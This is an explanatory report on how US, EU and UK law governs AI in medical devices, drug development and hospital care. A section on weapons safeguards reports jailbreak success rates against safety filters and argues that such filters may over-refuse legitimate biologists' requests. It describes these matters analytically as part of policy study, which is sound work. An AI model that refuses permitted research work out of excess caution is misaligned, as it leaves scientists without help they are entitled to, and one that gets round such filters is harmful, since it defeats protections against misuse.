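It is unclear whether the FDA counts UpDoc as a generative AI device. The company describes it as the first FDA-cleared platform with patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). Yet a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The explanation may be a 2024 FDA definition that covers devices to which generative AI is "integral". If a formula sets the dose, the agency may see the conversation as just another way to enter data. UpDoc would then be a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a model that chooses the treatment itself, as the treatment-planning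 company's model does.

### What a developer could put in a master file, and what it would gain

The FDA's main idea for involving the model developer is a voluntary master file. The developer would send confidential information about its model straight to the agency, and a device maker could cite the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc of the law firm Morrison Foerster compared this to drug regulation, where a gel capsule maker tells the FDA how it makes the capsules without telling the drug companies that use them.

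The FDA would like the master file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses and limitations, its failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, its guardrails, the availability of audit logs, and commitments to give notice of updates. The master file programme already exists, and Innolitics reports that the FDA suggested, in its minutes of a 2024 meeting, using it for a model inside another company's device. A willing developer could therefore probably file now.

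The arrangement helps the regulator more than the device maker. If a file showed that a model often errs on children's doses, the FDA's reviewer could ask for more tests, but the device maker might never learn why. The maker would still be responsible for a weakness that its supplier and the FDA both knew about. In the EU, by contrast, the model provider also gives its documentation to the device maker.

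Developers have some reasons to take part. One file could serve many customers, and the developer would not have to reveal trade secrets to device makers that might compete with it. Innolitics thinks that helping customers through FDA review could set a developer apart from its rivals. But the FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

Frontier developers have considerable reasons not to file. Medical devices are probably a small share of their sales, and promising notice of updates could slow releases for their other customers. A developer that lists diagnosis as a supported use might also find it harder to argue that its general chatbot has no medical purpose. Developers will most likely file when large device makers refuse to buy without a file. A start-up lacks that leverage, but it could benefit from a file that a bigger customer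 had demanded.

### Whether a published safety framework could fill the file

Large frontier developers already write safety frameworks and transparency reports under the state laws, so reusing them would take little extra work. But these documents cover only a small part of what the FDA asks for.

| Wanted for the master file | What the state frontier laws require |
|---|---|
| Architecture and origin of training data | Nothing on either |
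| Supported uses and known limitations | Intended uses and general restrictions on use |
| Failures in health care and results by patient group | Nothing |
| Guardrails | Measures against catastrophic risk |
| Notice of updates | A new report when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model |
| Audit logs | Nothing |

A framework describes how a company keeps its model from helping to make a weapon. That could answer a reviewer's question about a drug-design tool, but not one about insulin. System cards are more promising because some developers choose to include medical tests in them, and the FDA envisions them as a source for the file. But the results would describe the model alone, so the device maker would still have to test its own product.

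A reviewer would have more reason to trust a medical error rate in a master file filed with the FDA than the same figure in a blog post. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime on any subject, while the state laws' penalties for false statements do not extend to medical accuracy.

### When the developer updates the model

A device maker may finish testing in March and find in April that the model's developer has replaced the version it tested. The FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes but has not settled on an answer.

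Existing law partly addresses what happens when a supplier changes the model. Under the rule cited in UpDoc's clearance letter, a maker needs a new clearance if a change in the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The rule covers a change "in a device" and has no exception for changes made by a supplier. If the maker fails to apply when it should, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded. A maker could therefore break the law because of an update it neither chose nor noticed.

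A maker can avoid a new application for future changes if the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA's summary of UpDoc's plan lists changes to default values and clinical definitions, insulin product references, dosing features, the user interface (including more languages) and methods of entering data, but it does not list replacing the language model.

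UpDoc's plan also requires every modified version to pass all of its automated tests and leave the fixed dosing logic intact. That standard suits a formula, but a language model may word the same correct answer in many ways, so its tests would need pass marks based on error rates. The deeper problem, according to Hall Render, is that these plans cover changes specified in advance, and a device maker can't specify how another company will change its model next year. A plan could instead specify the test and let the device maker adopt any new version of the model that matches the old one on the original benchmarks. The FDA treats re-benchmarking as one way to manage changes, but it hasn't committed to approving such plans.

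For now, device makers can pin their product to a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one, and rerun a standard set of cases every night to catch unannounced changes. Innolitics proposed the nightly test to the FDA in 2024. Pinning works only until the developer retires that version, so the maker also depends on contract terms about notice and support.

### What industry and its critics want

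The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports the two-axis grid as a tool for managing risk but wants the FDA to decide first whether section 520(o) excludes a function. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design around them. It also objects to the word "competency" because it could imply that a device has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks.

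The Chamber opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is sound, but the FDA's concern still applies to the second tool, because no professional sees the advice before the patient acts on it.

Device makers resist new monitoring rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade association AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request, argued that the agency should use the quality systems makers already run. Owens considers monitoring standards too loose. In her experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well after sale. AdvaMed's position is easier to defend for a device that changes only when its maker changes it. Lenz notes that existing quality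 rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative device can drift without a design change.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are focusing on administrative tools and other products that fall outside device law until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

### How the UK compares

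The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from a product's intended purpose, so a general chatbot sold without medical claims is normally outside device law. But British law has no counterpart to section 520(o), so a tool that lists treatment options for doctors is more likely to count as a device in the UK than in the United States. Independent approved bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class before sale, and the MHRA supervises those bodies and the market.

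In 2023 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans, which cover model updates. Since 2024 the MHRA has also run AI Airlock, a programme in which it and device makers try out ways of testing AI devices before the rules are settled. FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

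## How the rules apply to drug discovery

Unlike a diagnosis or treatment plan suggested by AI, a molecule designed with AI must pass tests in cells, animals, volunteers and patients before doctors can prescribe it. If the model is wrong, the molecule will usually fail one of those tests, and the company loses its investment. Trial participants also face some risk, because a molecule can pass every laboratory test and still harm people.

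Drug regulators judge the molecule and rarely need to know how a company found it. They are interested in AI when the company uses it to produce evidence about a drug, such as a prediction that replaces an animal study.

### One molecule from target to approval

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. One program analysed data from scarred tissue, scientific papers and patents, and ranked a protein called TNIK as the top candidate of its type. Another generated and refined a molecule to block TNIK. Insilico says that its projects take 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for formal safety studies, compared with two and a half to four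 years by traditional methods, and that its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

No regulator had to approve any of that work. In the United States, the first formal checkpoint is the investigational new drug application, which a company files before testing a drug in people. The FDA then examines the laboratory and animal results, the manufacturing and the trial plan. It would have reason to ask about AI at this point only if a model produced some of those results.

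The trials have been conventional. The Phase IIa study gave 71 patients in China a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Side effects were about equally common in all the groups, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) also reported. Patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group's average fell by 20.3 millilitres. Each group had only roughly 18 patients, so the result justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the drug works.

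The larger trial, which Insilico announced in July 2026, will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects first results by December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030. The lead investigators work in China, so the first application may go to the Chinese regulator. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI speeds up the early work but that development then moves at the usual pace.

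| Stage | Use of AI | When the FDA would ask about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Ranked TNIK first | It would not |
| Designing the molecule | Generated and refined the structure | It would not |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Could predict toxicity | If a prediction supports or replaces a test |
| Clinical trials | Could select patients or measure results | If the output affects safety or the reliability of the results |
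| Manufacturing | Could inspect the product | If the output helps decide whether a batch is good enough |
| After sale | Could sort reports of side effects | Mostly at inspections |

Insilico also uses software to predict and improve the outcome of its trials. The FDA probably has no interest in this software if managers consult it only to decide which trial to fund, but it would want evidence that the software works if the company uses it to decide which patients may enrol.

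Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill also developed with AI, may reach the market first. It succeeded in two late-stage studies, and the company planned to apply to the FDA and other regulators in 2026, according to World Pharma Today.

### The FDA's seven steps for AI evidence

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explains how the agency would judge evidence of this kind. It describes seven steps for a sponsor, the company responsible for a trial or application, to establish a model's "credibility", meaning justified trust in its performance for one particular job.

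The sponsor first states the question the model will help answer. In the FDA's example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The results showed that some of them had been at low risk, so for the next trial the sponsor wants to know which participants can safely go home.

Step two is to define the context of use, which covers what the model does and what other evidence the sponsor will consider. For Drug A, the model would predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and characteristics recorded at the start, and that prediction alone would determine who goes home.

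Step three assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The model for Drug A is high-risk because its output alone determines the decision, and a participant could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The FDA contrasts this with a camera system that checks how full each vial of an injectable Drug B is. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so a mistake would also be serious, but the factory measures a sample from every batch by other means. This reduces the model's influence and makes the overall risk medium.

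In step four, the sponsor writes a plan for testing the model. The plan describes the model, its training data and how the sponsor will evaluate it. The test data should be independent of the data used in development, such as data from a different clinical trial. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person will review the model's output, the sponsor should test the person and the model together. The FDA may want very little of this for a low-risk model and all of it, or more, for a high-risk one. It strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before starting.

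The sponsor carries out the plan in step five and reports the results, including any departures from the plan, in step six. It may have to submit the report or only keep it ready for an inspection. Step seven is to decide whether the model is good enough for the job.

The FDA's example stops at step three, but invented figures can illustrate how the rest might go. Suppose 60 people in the test data had the reaction and the model classed 57 of them, or 95%, as high-risk. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%. If 40 participants in the new trial were going to have the reaction, two of them would be missed and sent home at the estimated rate, and five or six at the bottom of the interval. Because the reaction can kill, a sponsor would struggle to defend either number.

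Under step seven, the sponsor could then reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a blood test a few hours after the dose. It could also collect more data, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, try a different kind of model or give up on this use.

### Models that the sponsor did not build

The plan should also specify whether the sponsor started from a pre-trained model and, if so, what data was used to train it originally. A sponsor that fine-tunes a frontier model usually can't provide this information because the developer keeps it secret. The biotechnology trade group BIO told the FDA that sponsors often rely on outside vendors and do not own or have full access to the models they use, according to RAPS. BIO asked the agency to find ways to get the information directly from vendors while protecting their secrets, much as a master file could for devices.

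Updates are a problem for models used in manufacturing, because a factory may run the same system for years. Under the draft, companies should monitor such models and retest them after significant changes. The predetermined change control plan exists only for devices, as Henderson points out in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, but drug makers have a partial substitute. They can propose in the marketing application which features of a model they will treat as fixed and how they will handle changes to those features, so they can learn in advance which changes they may make without applying first.

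### Still a draft, and silent on discovery

The guidance is still a draft, although comments closed in April 2025. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists no final version. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and a sponsor could use another method that satisfied the underlying law. But the FDA's drug centre had already received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, most of them for cancer drugs, an agency official said, as RAPS reported.

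Staff changes have made the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's contact for the draft when it came out, said it was unclear who was leading AI work across the agency. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that the drug centre plans further guidance on checking AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical studies.

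The draft expressly excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as a language model that helps write the application, unless its use affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a podcast transcript from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, explains that the draft's scope parallels what the FDA regulates.

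The exclusion is sensible as long as discovery produces only a candidate for testing. It is harder to apply when a sponsor later uses a prediction made during discovery in an application. Suppose a model that helped design a molecule also predicted that the molecule would not damage the heart, and the sponsor cites that prediction to justify a smaller safety study. The prediction now supports a regulatory decision, so the sponsor should expect the seven steps to apply to it. A sponsor that kept no records at the design stage would have trouble showing how it trained and tested the model.

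Henderson advises companies not to assume that discovery will stay outside the rules, because the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) framework already includes it. But the EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI treats discovery as generally low-risk, since poor performance there mainly hurts the company, and calls for higher standards where the results are part of the evidence that regulators review.

### The joint American and European principles

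In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly issued ten principles, which appear in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They call for:

- design that respects ethical and human-centred values
- validation and oversight in proportion to risk
- compliance with legal, technical and scientific standards
- a clear context of use
- experts in both the AI and the field where it is used
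- traceable records of data and decisions
- sound model design and software engineering
- tests of the complete system, including how people work with it
- monitoring and periodic re-evaluation
- plain-language information for users and patients about performance and limits.

The principles on risk and context of use match the central ideas of the FDA's draft, so a sponsor could reasonably prepare one set of evidence for both agencies. But the principles set no pass marks, and McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* describes them as an indication of future guidance rather than formal guidance. They cover the same phases as the FDA's draft, from laboratory and animal studies to monitoring after sale, but not discovery. This counts against Henderson's view that the two agencies are visibly converging on discovery.

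### The EU's exemption for scientific research

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption does not exclude commercial research, so a model that a drug company trains and uses only to propose molecules should qualify. A separate exemption covers research on AI products before they are sold or put into use, but not tests in real-world conditions.

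The main limit on the exemption is the word "solely". A general chatbot does not become exempt because a chemist uses it, and its provider still has all the duties that apply to general-purpose models. The exemption then does little for the chemist's employer, who also has less need of it because designing molecules is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in the life cycle of a medicine fall outside the high-risk requirements.

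The exemption also ends when a research tool starts to guide patient care. Suppose a company trains a model on genetic data to find drug targets, then sells it to hospitals to predict which cancer patients will respond to the drug. The product would then probably be a diagnostic device and a high-risk system. It would also need better evidence. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard framework for classifying genetic variants counts a computer prediction only as supporting evidence, and requires validated laboratory tests for strong evidence about a variant's function.

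The rules are harder to apply to clinical trials. The model for Drug A is used for research, but its output also determines how closely a hospital monitors trial participants. According to the FDA's draft, such a model may itself be a medical device, depending on its intended use. In Europe, a sponsor would be taking a considerable risk by relying on the research exemption for this model.

### How weapons safeguards affect biologists

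Frontier AI safety laws affect drug companies mainly through the developers that supply their models, because large developers must assess whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They test a model's knowledge of laboratory work, hire specialists to look for dangerous answers, and compare how well people perform harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stronger safeguards against biological misuse to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help someone without expert training.

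The safeguards include training a model to refuse, running separate filters on questions and answers, and closing suspicious accounts. But legitimate and malicious requests can look alike. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus enters cells, and a toxicologist needs to know why a compound is poisonous. A filter may have only the text of the request, with no information about the laboratory that sent it.

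Anthropic measured this trade-off in tests it published in early 2025. Filters aimed at weapons questions cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. That small increase is reassuring for the average user, but it is weak evidence of how the filters affect biologists. If one request in 500 concerned laboratory biology, a filter could block every one of them and add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. It would be more useful to measure the refusal rate among working biologists in each field, because virologists are likely to be refused more often than people who study plant growth.

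Developers have responded with access programmes for vetted users. In 2025, OpenAI announced a programme that offers life-science institutions a model that answers more research questions but still refuses to help with weapons. Anthropic has said it can exempt trusted customers from some filters. These programmes suit a large drug company better than a start-up or a university laboratory in a poorer country, because the large company can document its security and biosafety controls.

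The state laws neither require nor forbid programmes that exempt some customers from safety filters, but a large developer would be wise to describe in its safety framework how it grants these exemptions. If the developer promised in its framework to apply filters to every user, switching them off for a selected customer could be a violation.

Access can also depend on nationality. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, amid concern about Mythos's ability to find software flaws. While such an order is in force, a drug company may have to stop chemists who are not US citizens from using a model, even if the order is unrelated to chemistry.

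### Whether compute thresholds miss biological models

Some of the most capable biological models are trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text, with far less computing power than frontier language models. The Evo 2 figure below applies the rule of thumb for training compute to the model's 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The other figures are published estimates.

| Model | Trained on | Operations | Share of EU threshold (10^25) | Share of US state threshold (10^26) |
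|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM (BioMap, 2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 2.2% |

Evo 2 would have needed about 45 times as much computing to reach the state threshold of 10^26 operations. Newer models may have come closer, but a specialised model can be very good at one scientific task without approaching it.

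Critics of the thresholds conclude that the laws overlook some of the models most relevant to biological weapons. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and all three models in the table exceed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The objection to a lower threshold is that it would burden ordinary research. A well-funded university group could afford 10^23 operations, which would take 64 chips 18 days at 10^15 operations a second each. Most such models help scientists study enzymes, crops or inherited disease. The burden would depend on the duties attached. A short report on each new model would cost a laboratory little, but a full safety framework with yearly audits could take up much of its budget.

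Changing the threshold alone would also achieve less than critics hope, because a model that produces only protein sequences may be too narrow for the state laws to cover, whatever its size. EU law has a similar gap. CSIS notes that the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but this power covers only general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

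Defenders of the current thresholds can argue that general models deserve closer attention than specialised ones. A specialised model is of little use to someone who can't interpret its output or do the laboratory work, while a frontier chatbot can explain both to a beginner. This is a strong argument about amateurs but a weaker one about trained scientists, who can already use the specialised tools. It weakens further as AI agents learn to operate those tools for people without the training.

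The critics are therefore right about the gap, but lowering the compute threshold is a poor way to close it. A rule based on what a model learned from, or what it can do, would catch fewer harmless projects than a lower threshold would. Evo 2's developers took a similar approach when they left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This protects less once a model's weights are public, because others can train the model further.

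## The laws that bind hospitals and clinicians when they use AI

In the United States, hospitals that use AI in patient care must follow federal rules on discrimination, health records and privacy, as well as state laws on AI in care and licensing laws that reserve medical decisions for people. A compliance officer would start with the federal rules because they apply in every state.

### Discrimination through decision tools

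Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly every hospital must comply because it treats Medicare or Medicaid patients. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended the ban to "patient care decision support tools" in a rule in the Federal Register (2024). The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. It therefore almost certainly covers a chatbot that doctors consult about a diagnosis.

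The rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools it uses take one of the protected characteristics as an input, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*.

A kidney-function formula with a term for race clearly uses race as a variable. A general language model has no fixed list of inputs, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't use race or sex as a variable. A hospital would be unwise to rely on that argument, because nearly every case that a doctor types in includes the patient's age and sex, and many mention ethnicity.

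The hospital can test for the problem. Suppose it takes 200 past cases of chest pain, writes two versions of each that differ only in the patient's race, and asks the model whether to order a heart scan. The model recommends the scan in 120 cases when the patient is white and in 104 when the patient is Black. In 20 cases it recommends the scan only for the white version, and in 4 only for the Black version. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in 600 tests. The hospital could then warn its doctors, tell them to leave race out of the prompt unless it matters clinically, or stop using the model for chest pain.

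When HHS issued the rule, it said it would judge "reasonable efforts" partly by the hospital's size, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about bias, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A hospital that used a chatbot for diagnosis against the developer's terms would find it harder to show reasonable efforts.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and usually seeks a corrective agreement, but the most severe penalty is the loss of federal funding. Patients can also sue, although a claim of racial discrimination normally requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish from a model's statistical patterns.

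In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the 2024 rule that had widened the definition of sex discrimination. HHS (2026) gave notice of the decision in June, and LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that HHS will not enforce the vacated provisions. The section on decision tools is separate and appears to remain in force.

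Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology pointed to changed policy priorities, a reorganised department and compliance resources that HHS had taken offline. In April 2025 the president also ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without intent, which include most cases of algorithmic bias. Hospitals still have reason to comply, since a later administration could investigate conduct from these years.

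### Information about AI inside health-records software

Most hospitals keep patient records in software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a part of HHS. The HTI-1 rule requires the software's developers to give users 31 items of information, often called a model card, about any predictive tool they supply with it. These items include the tool's intended use, its training data, and measures of its validity and fairness.

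Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule's transparency duty falls on the software developer, not the hospital. A developer that ignores it risks losing its certification. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include a language model that recommends a diagnosis, but only if the model comes with the certified software. It does not require anyone to give the hospital a model card for a general chatbot that doctors open in a browser.

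This requirement may soon disappear. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, dropping the model card requirement. ONC still listed the rule as a proposal in August 2026. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change to decision support would apply from the date of the final rule, so developers could stop supplying the cards then.

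According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC's reasons are that the cards have shown no clinical usefulness and that the White House wants less AI regulation. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. ONC is probably right that few doctors read a technical sheet between patients. But the cards are more useful to the hospital committee that chooses the tools, which also needs them to comply with section 1557. If ONC removes the rule, the committee will have to get the same information by contract.

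### Privacy

HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records to treat patients. It also lets an outside company process those records for the hospital after signing a business associate agreement, which requires the company to protect the data and limits how it may use them. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account that no such agreement covers has probably made an unlawful disclosure, even if the answer helps the patient.

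Making patient data anonymous under HIPAA takes more than deleting the name. Under the simpler of the law's two methods, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates and place names, so a note with an admission date and a home town still counts as identifiable. The other method requires a qualified expert to determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

A hospital may generally fine-tune a model on its own records to improve its own care. If a vendor wants to use those records to train a product for other customers, the records must normally be anonymised or the patients must authorise the use. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a hospital that fine-tunes on identifiable records should protect the resulting weights as it protects the records.

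Civil penalties rise with the degree of fault, up to roughly $2 million a year for repeated breaches of one provision. In January 2025 HHS proposed stricter security rules that would require hospitals to keep a written inventory of technology that handles patient data, including AI. The existing rule applies unless HHS completes that revision.

### State laws on AI in care

State legislatures have mostly regulated particular uses. The examples in the table show the main types.

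| Type of law | Example | Duty | Party bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling patients | California AB 3030 | Add a disclaimer, and a way to reach a person, to clinical messages written by generative AI | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Action by the facility's regulator or the medical board |
| AI in diagnosis | Texas SB 1188 | Review records made with AI and tell the patient about its use | Clinicians | From $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending on intent |
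| Insurance denials | California SB 1120 | Have a licensed professional decide whether care is medically necessary | Health plans and insurers | Fines; a wilful breach by a health plan can be a crime |
| AI therapy | Illinois HB 1806 | Do not offer therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use it only for support | Anyone offering therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Posing as a clinician | Colorado HB 26-1263 | Do not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's service | Operators of public chatbots | Attorney general can sue for a deceptive trade practice |
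| High-stakes decisions | Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell people about automated decisions and explain bad outcomes | Developers and deployers, with a wide exemption for hospitals | Up to $20,000 per violation |

California's disclosure law requires no disclaimer on AI-written messages that a licensed person reads and reviews before they go out. For many hospitals, this exception matters more than the rule. A hospital can have AI draft replies to patients without disclosing it, as long as a nurse or doctor checks each one. This gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians review AI drafts, which is good if they actually check them.

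Colorado passed several such laws in 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from the Colorado Hospital Association, explains what they mean for hospitals. Under HB 26-1139, from 1 January 2027, a reviewer may not deny or delay coverage on grounds of medical necessity solely because of an AI system's output. A qualified professional must independently review and approve the decision. This helps hospitals when an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's scan, but the law also binds hospitals that carry out such reviews themselves.

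The same act bars insurers from covering psychotherapy by AI, and mental health providers from billing for therapy that AI delivers without human oversight. A companion law, HB 26-1195, took effect on 12 August 2026. It forbids licensed mental health professionals from letting AI conduct therapy or produce treatment recommendations that no professional has reviewed. They must also get a patient's informed consent before AI records or transcribes a session. A hospital that gives all its doctors the same AI note-taking software therefore needs a separate consent step in its psychiatric clinic.

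Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, could cover a hospital's own symptom checker if the public can use it. From 1 January 2027, operators must make certain disclosures to users, have a procedure for messages about suicide or self-harm, and add safeguards for minors.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's SB 26-189 is the broadest state law in the table, and its exemptions show how legislatures have treated hospitals in general AI laws. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists the requirements the legislature dropped: a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programmes, impact assessments, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general.

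Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields that include health care, insurance and employment. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the result. An organisation that uses such technology must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the decision and the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overrule the system. They must also look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the system's output.

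Almost none of this applies to a Colorado hospital's clinical work. The act exempts HIPAA-covered organisations, and their vendors for services supplied to them. It also exempts FDA-regulated devices, and drug and device research under FDA oversight. CHA (2026) reported that hospital leaders sat on the governor's AI task force and secured the exemption for HIPAA-covered organisations.

Three duties remain for hospitals. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include in the existing notice of patients' rights. They must follow the full rules when they use AI in employment decisions, such as ranking applicants for nursing jobs. They must also make disclosures when AI helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance, such as discounted care. Either in advance or within 30 days of a refusal, the hospital must explain the system's role,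 the types of information it uses, how to correct an error such as a wrong income figure, and how to ask for human review where that is available.

A healthcare provider qualifies for the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company that treats Colorado patients from another state may have to give the full set of notices. A cash-only clinic may also have to give them if HIPAA does not cover it because it sends no electronic claims.

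An oddity in the law's drafting could also deny hospitals the 60 days that an ordinary business would usually get to fix a violation before the attorney general sues. Hospitals are exempt from the section that grants this period but not from the one that requires them to post a general notice, and breaking any part of the law is a deceptive trade practice. Read literally, the law gives a hospital that forgets the notice no right to the 60 days, though a court or the attorney general might well allow it the time anyway. Patients cannot sue under this law over a missing notice, because it creates no private right of action.

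The case for the exemption is that other laws already regulate clinical decisions, and that having to explain each AI-influenced choice within 30 days would take staff away from patients. This argument is persuasive for a list of possible diagnoses that a doctor reviews and mostly rejects. It is weaker where a score determines who gets a scarce appointment or a place in a treatment programme. Such a decision looks much like one on credit or housing, but the patient gets only a sentence in a general notice.

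Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded to the 6 October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It objected that the state Department of Law's statement, in a cover letter, that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind the attorney general later. It also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties apply. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation,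 according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply if a person understands the output, analyses it and has the authority to decide otherwise. The rules are also based on a privacy statute that covers businesses above certain sizes and excludes non-profits, which run many American hospitals.

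### Licensing and Utah's prescription trial

Every state reserves the practice of medicine for licensed people, and no state licenses software as a doctor. A model can suggest a diagnosis or draft a prescription, but a clinician has to make the decision. Licensing therefore limits autonomous AI more firmly than any of the newer state laws, though it doesn't specify how long a doctor must review a suggestion before accepting it. A doctor who approves every suggestion without reviewing it risks discipline from the medical board and a malpractice claim.

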